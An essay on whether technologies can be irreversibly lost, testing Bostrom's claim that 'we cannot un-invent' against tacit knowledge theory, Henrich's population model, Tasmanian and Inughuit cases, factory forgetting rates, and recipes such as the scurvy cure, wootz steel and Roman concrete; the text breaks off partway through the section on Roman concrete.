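# Can knowledge be undone? Lost, secret and abandoned technologies as evidence

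## What it means to say a discovery cannot be undone

The irreversibility of invention is the idea that once somebody has found out how to do something, humanity cannot go back to not knowing it. People mostly state this in passing, as if it were obvious, yet arguments about dangerous technology rely heavily on it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Much of the history of technology seems to contradict him. Craftsmen have died without passing on their recipes, and engineers with a full set of drawings have found that the drawings alone were not enough to build the machine again. Whether such cases refute Bostrom depends on what "cannot un-invent" means and on what a technology consists of.

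### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. On his account, people are good at taking balls out but have no way of putting one back, so their only strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

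The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present one. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group, states have no reliable way to solve the worst problems between them, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

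The vulnerable world hypothesis depends little on irreversibility. A technology that wrecked a civilization within a year would do so even if people could have eliminated it nine years later. But irreversibility matters for the remedy. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, because he finds the milder responses inadequate. If people could retire a dangerous technology by forgetting it, or reliably keep it secret, the case for permanent mass surveillance would be much weaker.

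The paper is also less absolute than its best-known sentence. Bostrom allows that "technological regress" can end a period of vulnerability, and he calls the world permanently vulnerable only if no regress occurs and no protection is possible. He would welcome regress in uranium enrichment but doubts that anyone could bring it about on purpose.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. The claim that technologies cannot be un-invented is easier to examine, because it is partly about the past and there are historical cases to check it against.

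### Three readings of "irreversible"

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Such a device is physically impossible. Bostrom then describes attempts to contain the discovery and makes three different claims about why they fail.

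One claim is that the knowledge is permanent. Bostrom writes that even after a collapse of civilization, survivors would remember the dangerous insight and pass it down the generations. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar claim about technology in general on American radio in 2011, when he said that no species of technology had ever gone globally extinct. The researcher Matthijs Maas takes that remark as his starting point in *Technically Lost*. Permanence is the strongest reading and the easiest to refute, because one well-documented technology that everybody lost would disprove it.

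Bostrom then falls back on the claim that if people did forget, they would make the discovery again once they resumed research in nuclear physics. The facts of nature don't change, the reasoning goes, so anyone who keeps asking the same questions will find them. The Soviet bomb fits this pattern. It came four years after the end of the war with the help of spies, and Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, estimates that it would have taken another year or two without them. The claim that lost knowledge will be recovered is compatible with any amount of forgetting, so it is hard to refute without a time limit. A technique still missing after a thousand years might yet be rediscovered. Bostrom's claim also depends on somebody doing research in the neighbouring science.

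The remaining claim is that undoing a discovery would demand great sacrifices. A government in the thought experiment could in principle remove the danger by removing the ingredients. Bostrom describes it confiscating glass and batteries, paying informants, sending police to raid private homes, and executing people on the spot. People could get rid of the technology, then, but they would come close to giving up modern life. On this reading, how hard a technology is to remove depends on what its ingredients are. Actual nuclear weapons require material that is difficult and expensive to produce, and seventy-three years after Hiroshima only nine states had them. Bostrom credits this partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

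Irreversibility becomes a matter of degree once it depends on cost. Some of the most careful work on those degrees addresses the opposite problem, whether a state could give up nuclear weapons irreversibly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) takes from an earlier study by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo the idea of a spectrum based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. The spectrum runs from a state that has taken its warheads apart but kept the components and everything else, to one that has abandoned both the weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie adopts a distinction between "adequate" irreversibility, which a state can increase step by step, and "total" irreversibility, which no state can reach. A disarmed state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and expense, would probably succeed.

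This grants Bostrom's point for a government willing to commit whatever resources and time are needed. But most decisions are not made by such governments, and a state that would need decades and a new industry is in a very different position from one that would need a few months.

### The parts of a technology

The word "technology" is also ambiguous. Ritchie, drawing on work by Shove, Pantzar and Watson, describes a technology as a set of linked elements: materials, competencies (know-how and background understanding) and meanings (beliefs and motives), to which he adds institutions. For historical cases it helps to divide the know-how further, which gives six parts. People can lose any of these while keeping the others.

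The part of a discovery that spreads most easily is the knowledge that it is possible, which can be stated in a sentence and understood without training. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that everyone who tried to build an atomic bomb after 1945 already knew it could be done, which the Manhattan Project had to establish for itself. Maas notes that the first American thermonuclear test, in 1952, is generally thought to have spurred on the Soviet project for the same reason. Nielsen compares the effect to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. His example is artificial intelligence, where early warnings of danger seem to have inspired several people to start what became leading AI companies. This effect also makes it hard to begin keeping a discovery secret. Bostrom imagines Szilard having to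 choose between telling his colleagues why they should stop publishing, which would spread the idea, and withholding the reason, which would leave them unpersuaded. Still, people do sometimes forget that something was ever done. Maas mentions a block-printing industry in the medieval Middle East that scholars had lost all trace of until recently.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge written down in words, formulas, drawings or code. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that can travel by "impersonal means" such as documents and computer files. A library can hold it for centuries even if no reader understands it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, or that nobody can. People acquire it by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

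Published papers on a machine may not be enough for others to build it. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. According to Dennis, laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without a student of Lawrence's on the premises, and when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he got one.

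Materials and tools come next, and they are not always separate from skill, because skill can be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later automated much of that skill, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to run the machine. This makes a technology easier to spread, but it may also leave users unable to do the work if the machines stop coming, since they never learned the older craft.

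Large technologies also need an organisation. Ritchie writes that a nuclear weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding the programmes, training recruits and maintaining politicians' interest. A medieval dyer needed less, but still relied on suppliers and an apprentice.

The last consideration is whether people want to use the discovery. An opinion article at Common Dreams argues that people can abandon a bad idea without forgetting it, and cites Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft driven by a series of nuclear explosions. Physicists spent years on it, and the idea is still in libraries, but nobody flies such a ship. Ritchie also separates capacity from intent, and thinks that stigma can make a practice very hard to revive. He compares this to slavery, which a country like Britain could legalise again only after social changes that are difficult to imagine.

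Abandonment of this kind does not at first contradict Bostrom's claim about knowledge. Ritchie borrows the scholar Zahar Koretsky's distinction between weak decline, in which people stop making or using a technology but all its parts remain, and strong decline, in which the parts have decayed and the people who knew the work have gone. Reversing weak decline can be straightforward. Reversing strong decline is very hard, though Ritchie does not call it impossible. Weak decline tends to become strong decline over time, because no one trains successors in a trade that has no work.

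### What people know and cannot say

Of the six parts, tacit knowledge most often decides whether a written record is enough. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may even have the wrong theory about it. Recognising a face is similar. The British police of the day assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but used the result only as one clue among others. Polanyi also describes how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

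Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. If he shifts his attention to the movements, he rides worse, just as a batsman plays worse when he looks at his bat instead of the ball. An observer with the right instruments can identify some of the movements afterwards, and Polanyi grants that this helps in training. But however good the teaching, the pupil must still learn to put the movements together by his own effort.

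Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, found this less mysterious. He saw nothing about cycling that could not in principle be put into words, and he remembered no apprenticeship, only falling off constantly until he sometimes stayed on. Computer programs were already doing parts of medical diagnosis, another of Polanyi's favourite examples, using rules of thumb that their makers had extracted from human experts one at a time. But Nyíri still accepted part of the idea. He argued that some traditions merely abbreviate what people could have spelled out, while others carry knowledge that nobody can separate from the way one generation hands it to the next, so that the knowledge is lost when the tradition dissolves.

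So we cannot tell whether a skill is at risk just from knowing that it is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what prevents people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later article by Collins, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the other person needs to hear. An everyday example would be a family recipe that never mentions resting the dough because everyone in that kitchen has always done it.

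Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins agrees with Nyíri that science could describe it in principle, but reading the description would not enable a beginner to balance.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Staying upright on a bicycle is somatic, but riding through traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, which varies from place to place and is learned by living there. Language works the same way. In Collins's other example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable depends on a community's standards. He sees no way at present to make this kind of knowledge explicit, but he declines to predict that nobody ever will.

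Real skills usually mix all three kinds, and the learner cannot tell them apart because each seems to come only from spending time with someone who knows. One can infer from Collins's scheme, though it is not his finding, that people should lose each kind differently. Relational knowledge disappears for trivial reasons, and a few frank conversations before the expert retired would have saved it. Somatic knowledge dies with the last practitioner, but a newcomer with the tools and enough patience can recover it by trial and error, the way Nyíri learned to cycle. Collective knowledge should be the hardest to restore, because once the group has dispersed, newcomers have nobody to join. MacKenzie and Spinardi call the loss of a technology "uninvention" when no one remains who has the tacit knowledge to make it.

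### Types of loss

Maas approaches the matter from the other end and asks what is missing afterwards. He lists five types of loss, any number of which can strike the same technology:

- Artefactual loss: no original example survives.
- Epistemic loss: people no longer know that the technology existed, or are unsure whether it did.
- Understanding or design loss: the recipe or technique has gone.
- Semantic loss: the objects survive and nobody knows what they were for. The small hollow Roman dodecahedra in museum collections are a likely instance.
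- Production base loss: people understand the technology and can no longer manufacture it, because a resource has run out, the tacit knowledge has gone or the factories have closed.

Maas also ranks technologies from least to most lost. Obsolete devices that a few enthusiasts still make are near the top. What he calls "withered" technologies are lower. Engineers understand these in theory but could make them only after spending a long time rebuilding skills or industry. Genuine losses, which nobody today knows how to make, are near the bottom. The lowest rank is for any technologies that have been forgotten entirely, which no survey can count.

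### Four questions for every case

A useful description of a lost technology identifies which part of it people lost. A workshop that has kept its drawings but lost its fitters would have to recover the technology in a different way from one that has good fitters but no ore.

Often only a single firm or country lost a technology while its neighbours kept using it. The crossbow existed in ancient Greece, but Byzantines of the twelfth century seem to have taken it for a barbarian novelty. Such a local loss does not refute anything Bostrom wrote, though it can matter a great deal to the people concerned.

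Cases of recovered knowledge differ in how long the knowledge was lost and how it came back. Ten years and a thousand years both count as recovery, but only the longer gap would give much protection against a dangerous technology. The knowledge may have survived with a forgotten carrier, been reconstructed from records, or been discovered afresh by someone with no link to the original. Only fresh discovery supports the idea that a lost discovery will always be made again.

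In functional replacement, a different method provides the same capability while the original method stays lost. Historians still dispute the composition of Greek fire, the Byzantine incendiary weapon, but later weapons have long since matched it. Such cases give little reason to hope that a dangerous capability might one day disappear. Replacement also helps explain why some methods stay lost for so long, since people who already have something as good have little reason to look for the old method.

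## Skills that fade when too few people practise them

Some peoples have lost a useful craft without gaining anything as good in its place. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected cases from the Pacific in a 1912 paper, "The Disappearance of Useful Arts". The clearest is the Torres Islands, at the northern end of Vanuatu, whose first settlers must have come in seaworthy canoes. When Rivers did his fieldwork in the early twentieth century, the islanders had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands went without canoes for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century those on the largest island were relearning how to build them, though their boats were still poor. Mangarevans also replaced seagoing canoes with rafts, and elsewhere in Oceania people stopped making pottery or bows.

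Rivers argued that neither a shortage of materials nor the arrival of substitutes could consistently explain these losses. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) agrees that it is hard to see why people on a small island would not need a good canoe, but he admits that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to favour any one explanation.

### The Polar Inuit

A better-documented loss comes from north-west Greenland. The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live beside the North Water, a stretch of sea that stays open when the water around it freezes. Their ancestors settled there in the thirteenth century with kayaks, large skin boats and whaling harpoons. When the British explorer John Ross met the Inughuit in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that they had no kayaks, bows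 or leisters (pronged fish spears), and that there were very few of them. They numbered about 140 in one nineteenth-century count and about 100 in a later one.

They had lost these skills in stages. According to *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, they stopped hunting bowhead whales early in the Little Ice Age and no longer used their big boats for whaling. Later, after a period of isolation and falling numbers, they stopped building kayaks and other things that required wood, and gave up the throwing harpoon. From then on, they hunted sea mammals only where they could reach them from the ice.

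The Inughuit may have lost the kayak later than that account suggests, since it puts the loss well before the nineteenth century. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) reports new, surprisingly recent radiocarbon dates for pieces of caribou antler from a kayak discovered north of the region in 1921. It argues that people there kept kayaking until shortly before the colonial period. If so, the Inughuit may have been without kayaks for only a few generations.

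The Inughuit regained the skills after Qillarsuaq, a fugitive from Baffin Island, reached them in the early 1860s. *Living in an oasis* recounts that he had killed a man in southern Baffin Island in the early 1840s and another after moving to the Pond Inlet region, then fled north. About sixteen Baffin Islanders made the move, and one of them later described how the group taught the Inughuit to make and use what they had lost.

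The Inughuit regained the kayak when a few neighbours who had kept the knowledge arrived, not by rediscovering it. It is less clear why they had lost it. Little driftwood reaches that coast, so a shortage of timber could have ended kayak building among people who still knew how to do it. After 1818 the Inughuit could also trade skins for wood from European ships, so teachers and timber arrived within the same half-century. Alternatively, an epidemic may have killed the older hunters. Under either explanation, kayak building could have ended without the skill fading gradually.

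### Henrich's model

Henrich proposed a way a skill could fade even though everyone tries to learn it from the best person available. Suppose N people are learning to make barbed spears. Each tries to copy the most skilful spear-maker of the previous generation. Most do worse than that spear-maker, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of these.

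When learners copy a master, the most common result lies α below the master's level, and β measures how widely the results spread around that point. A skill that is hard to learn by watching has a large α, and one that people get wrong in many different ways has a large β. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. The average of this curve lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average copy falls short of the master by α − 0.577β.

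But the master was better than average to begin with. In a Gumbel distribution the best of N people stands, on expectation, β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill over one generation is the gain from choosing the best person minus the loss in copying:

change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, a population needs about 1,670 learners to keep the skill. If α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the number by about 2.7, so a craft that is only slightly harder to copy can require a far larger population.

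The table gives the threshold for three skills and the change per generation, in multiples of β, in populations of 4,000 and 800 learners.

| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 | Change with 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

After a fall from 4,000 learners to 800, the easiest of the three skills therefore keeps improving, but more slowly, and the one of middle difficulty starts to decay. Henrich expects the decay to stop once people have settled for simpler tools that they can copy well enough.

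Variety in people's mistakes helps preserve a skill, because a wide spread produces more of the lucky errors that the next generation can copy. N is the number of people who learn from one another, so a small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners.

Bostrom's fallback claim is that people would rediscover whatever they forgot. In the model, a gifted individual in a population below the threshold may well reinvent a lost technique, but the people who copy it will lose it again because there are too few of them to maintain it. Henrich points out that this could happen repeatedly without leaving any trace for archaeologists.

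Nobody had measured α or β for any real craft when Henrich wrote, though he hoped experimental archaeologists would. The thresholds are therefore illustrations, and the model cannot predict how many people a given craft needs.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that is now under the Bass Strait. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal groups 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

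There were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians at that time. Men and women did different work, so Henrich halves the figure, then leaves out children and older people, who rarely take up new practices. That gives about 800 learners for any one craft. He thinks the pool had been much larger, extending into southern Australia, before isolation reduced it to roughly this size.

The archaeology partly fits the model. Over the period, stone tools became smaller and finer, and people brought the stone from farther away, while bone tools declined. At the site of Rocky Cape, the number of stone tools for every bone tool rose from three to fifteen between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. The model predicts this mixture of improvement and decay if working stone was easier to copy than working bone.

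A rival explanation is that the crafts were lost by chance. In a very small group, the few people who make barbed spears may happen to have no successors. But Henrich argues that chance would remove simple crafts as readily as difficult ones, and that some of the lost crafts should have reappeared over the following millennia, though as far as anyone can tell, none did.

He also compares the Tasmanians with other foragers, to test whether the cold, wet climate made elaborate tools pointless. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate even farther from the equator, yet they had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi lived in the tropics, on two islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia,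 and had little contact with the mainland. They and the Tasmanians ranked joint last in an anthropologist's comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. Isolation explains that result better than climate does, although two isolated peoples are a small sample.

### Doubts about what the Tasmanians lost

The most striking item on Henrich's list is fishing. On his reading of the evidence, fish supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, and they had stopped eating it by 3,800 years ago. When European visitors later offered them fish, they refused it with disgust. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the later layers while fish bones do not. He adds that his argument does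 not depend on fishing, since a failure to develop it would be just as puzzling as its loss. That may be true of his model, but if the Tasmanians never fished, they are much weaker proof that people can forget a technology. Henrich also acknowledges serious doubt about the old claim that they had lost the ability to make fire.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on to produce harder things, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and seaworthy bark canoes. If having too few people explained the loss, those harder skills should have disappeared first.

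The two sides disagree about the boats, which Henrich describes as crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull through cold water. They also disagree about what the bone tools were for. Henrich infers from wear marks that people used some of them to make winter clothing. Mainlanders in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks, while the Tasmanians tied wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin. Nobody has found the winter clothing, but if a tradition of making it disappeared along with the tools, the Tasmanians lost much more than the skill of sharpening bone.

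The Tasmanians may have had no more use for these things. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that their tools were sufficient for the tasks at hand, and that they more probably dropped skills because they had changed how they got their food. He also considers the time it takes to learn a skill. On that view, Tasmanians first abandoned the skills and then forgot them. Henrich replies that such explanations tend to address one oddity at a time, usually fishing. A full account would have to show that nets, barbed spears, good boats and winter clothing all stopped being worth the effort everywhere on the island, while foragers in equally harsh places kept them.

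The Tasmanian case seems too uncertain to be strong evidence. Bone tools disappeared there and did not return for more than three thousand years, but the reason is still unsettled. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 response to Vaesen's group, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.

### Whether numbers matter in general

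Vaesen and colleagues also attack the model's assumptions. Hardly anybody in a small society learns from the single best practitioner. Many field studies find that children learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or copy whatever is most common, population size makes no difference to skill. They also object that Henrich treats skill as fixed by talent and luck, when people can make up for a lack of gifted teachers by practising longer. A decline in skill need not lead people to abandon a technology. A village whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 may accept the smaller catch or trade for the rest.

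Some of this criticism does not apply to the model. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) defends the rule of copying the best as a deliberately cautious assumption. If learners can reach only the best person in their own neighbourhood, the effective pool shrinks and losses become more likely. His original paper also covers a mixed case, in which a fraction p of learning is from the best person and the rest is from parents. The change in skill is then p times as large, and the threshold stays the same. Purely parental learning is the case where p is zero. Henrich (2006) adds that people in small societies commonly learn from their parents first and then from anyone who does noticeably better, as Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters.

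A weakness of the mixed case is that its equation gives no change when everyone copies a parent (p = 0), so it treats that copying as free of loss. If children lost as much in copying their parents as in copying a master, there would be less selection to offset the same loss, and the threshold would be much higher. Skills would then fade more often than Henrich's figures suggest.

Comparisons between real societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two, one on ten fisher-farmer groups in Oceania and the other on 45 small food-producing societies, linked larger populations to more complex tools. The other six did not, and four of those found that complexity was associated only with environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies they examined relied on census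 figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A group of 300 that constantly visits its neighbours is part of a larger population in this sense. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute until somebody measures the contact between groups.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, since the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 men play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players saw demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then made their own over repeated rounds, and could learn from what others in their group had done. Larger groups lost less of what the demonstrations had taught them, improved the tools more often and were more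 likely to keep making both.

Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, arranged participants in ten successive "generations" and let each learner draw on either one or five people from the generation before. In one experiment, beginners had to recreate a picture with image-editing software. Performance improved steadily over the generations with five teachers but did not improve with one. The other experiment started with people trained to tie a set of difficult knots. Skill declined in both groups, but faster among learners with one teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five teachers outperformed every participant with one.

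The knot experiment is the closest thing to a controlled demonstration of a skill fading because there are too few people to learn from. It shows that this can happen, but not that it happens in populations of hundreds or thousands, where apprentices have years to practise and can ask questions. In their response, Henrich and colleagues cite the success of such tests by "independent researchers" as support for the models. The independence is only partial, because Derex and Muthukrishna both signed that response and Henrich co-authored the Muthukrishna experiments.

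### How fast factories forget

Factories can lose skill in the same way when they do too little of a job, and they keep records from which economists can estimate how quickly it goes. The starting point is the learning curve. As a plant turns out more of a product, it needs fewer hours of labour for each one. The traditional version of the curve counts everything the plant has ever made as experience, however long ago it was. Allowing for forgetting takes one extra term:

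K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + new output

K is the plant's stock of know-how, measured in units of production, and λ is the fraction of it retained from one month to the next. A λ of 1 means that no know-how is lost. If λ is 0.95 and production stops, 54 per cent of the stock is left after a year and 29 per cent after two.

Know-how can also shrink while the plant is still working. At a constant rate of production, K settles at the level where each month's new experience replaces the know-how lost that month. That level equals twenty months' output if λ is 0.95 and four months' output if λ is 0.75. If managers halve production and keep it there, K eventually halves too.

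The best-known estimates come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that the yards retained about 75 per cent of their know-how from month to month, which would leave only about 3 per cent after a year without production. Thompson (2007) re-examined the yards and found a loss nearer 5 per cent a month, which would leave more than half after a year. The gap shows how delicate these estimates are, since hours per ship can rise for reasons other than forgetting, such as a yard beginning to turn its attention to another type of vessel.

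Benkard (2000) studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner whose production rose and fell sharply during the 1970s and early 1980s. The hours of labour per plane went back up after Lockheed cut production, which ordinary learning curves could not explain. He estimated that the company lost about 39 per cent of its experience in a year, or roughly 4 per cent a month. Workers' experience on one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to the next. Thompson's figure is close to Benkard's, which suggests that a loss of around 5 per cent a month is more typical of heavy manufacturing than one of 25 per cent, though two products are a small sample.

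These are losses of productivity, closer to Ritchie's weak decline than to uninvention. A shipyard that has forgotten 97 per cent of what it learned is roughly back where it was when it began its first hull. It still has drawings, cranes and welders, and it can still build a ship, though slowly and expensively. It will then learn again, probably along much the same curve.

A production line loses more know-how the longer it stays closed. At 95 per cent monthly retention, about 0.2 per cent of the original know-how would remain after ten years. That figure is only illustrative, because it applies a rate estimated in working factories to one that has stood empty for a decade. By then many of the workers would have left, and the company might have scrapped the tools. But the figure agrees with Maas's survey of modern cases in *Technically Lost*, which found that tacit knowledge or the industrial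 base sometimes withered within little more than ten years after production ended. His examples include Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, and the F-1 engine of the Saturn V moon rocket.

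## Recipes lost because nobody knew which step mattered

A closed production line loses know-how that its workers once had, but other processes fail because of something the workers never knew. Suppose a pottery has always dug its clay from one pit, and a trace mineral in that clay stops the glaze from cracking. The potters have never tried any other clay, so they have had no chance to learn this. Their notes give the firing time and the glaze proportions, which they have experimented with, but list the material for the body of the pot only as "clay". When the pit runs out, they buy clay that looks the same and follow their notes exactly, and the glaze cracks.

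People find causes by comparing cases that differ, so they have nothing to compare when an ingredient never changes. Careful records help little, because nobody records what seems irrelevant. The makers usually have some theory of why their method works, and if it is false, they may believe a harmful change is safe. Interviewing the potters before they retired would have preserved what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but they could not have explained that an unchanging ingredient mattered, because they didn't know it did.

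### The wrong fruit and the wrong ore

The Royal Navy lost its remedy for scurvy this way, while still issuing what it thought was the same remedy. Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C and used to kill sailors who had gone months without fresh food. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and added something different to each pair's diet, including cider, vinegar, sea water and dilute sulphuric acid. The two men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest.

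Lind had found that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but he didn't know which substance in it was responsible. He believed that damp air helped cause the disease by blocking perspiration. He recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup so that it would keep on long voyages, which destroys much of the vitamin C. The navy nevertheless began issuing lemon juice regularly in 1795, and *Technically Lost* dates its full adoption to 1799. Scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet.

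Many doctors came to think that the acid in the juice cured scurvy, although neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone in Lind's earlier trial. Around 1860 the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British plantations in the West Indies. Limes are more acidic, so on the accepted theory they should have worked at least as well. People also used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for either fruit, which made the change look even smaller. But fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as protective as lemon juice, and manufacturers destroyed most of that protection when they processed and stored it.

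At first nobody noticed the mistake, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews reached fresh food in port before they fell ill. Its effects showed on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, whose men drank lime juice through the winter but collapsed with scurvy on the spring sledge journeys. An official inquiry blamed the commander, George Nares, for sending out the sledges without lime juice. Others lost faith in citrus altogether. By 1900 a popular theory held that scurvy was a form of poisoning from badly tinned meat. When scurvy broke out on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition in 1902, the men recovered after switching to fresh seal meat. This seemed to confirm the theory, but fresh meat also contains some vitamin C.

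The cure for scurvy was recovered through research on another disease. In Norway in 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs on grain, hoping to produce something like beriberi, but the animals developed scurvy. This was lucky, because guinea pigs, unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. Scientists could now compare how well foods prevented scurvy in a few weeks. Near the end of the First World War, Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London used the method to show how weak lime juice was. Their colleague Alice Henderson Smith went through the naval history and worked out that the "lime juice" behind the navy's success against scurvy had been lemon juice. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932.

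Lind's book had been in libraries the whole time. The navy had kept the explicit knowledge that citrus cures scurvy and lacked only the fact it needed to choose the right fruit. The case favours Bostrom's claim about rediscovery. The Norwegians put medicine back on the right track within about fifty years of the switch, even though they were not trying to recover a naval remedy. But they needed a laboratory, the right animal and a research programme on diet.

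The unrecorded ingredient in wootz steel was probably in the ore. Indian smelters made wootz in small crucibles, and smiths in India and the Middle East forged it into what Europeans called Damascus steel blades, which had a pattern like flowing water. The craft died out during the nineteenth century. In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray examined old blades and forged new ones, and concluded that the pattern depends on tiny amounts of elements such as vanadium, well under one part in ten thousand. As the smith repeatedly heats and hammers the steel, these traces cause hard particles of iron carbide to line up in bands. A smith who received steel from a different ore could have followed his father's method exactly and still produced a plain blade. Maas also attributes the loss partly to the exhaustion of ores that contained traces of vanadium, molybdenum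 and chromium. He thinks that nobody can yet reproduce the steel reliably, whereas Verhoeven and Pendray believed that they had done so. The ore theory explains why the method stopped working, but falling demand for swords and the disruption of Indian trade could have ended the craft even if the ore had not changed.

### Roman concrete

The best-known lost recipe is for Roman concrete, which still holds up the dome of the Pantheon. The concrete consists of lumps of rock or broken brick in a mortar of lime and, in much of Italy, volcanic ash. To get lime, builders burn limestone (calcium carbonate) in a kiln, which drives off carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime (calcium oxide). Quicklime then reacts violently with water to form slaked lime (calcium hydroxide), a step called slaking.

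Ordinary lime mortar hardens as its slaked lime absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and turns back into calcium carbonate. It therefore sets slowly in the middle of a thick wall and does not set under water. Mortar made with volcanic ash can set without air because the ash contains reactive silica and alumina, which combine with slaked lime and water to form a binder called calcium-aluminium-silicate hydrate. Engineers call any material that reacts this way a pozzolan, after Pozzuoli on the Bay of Naples.

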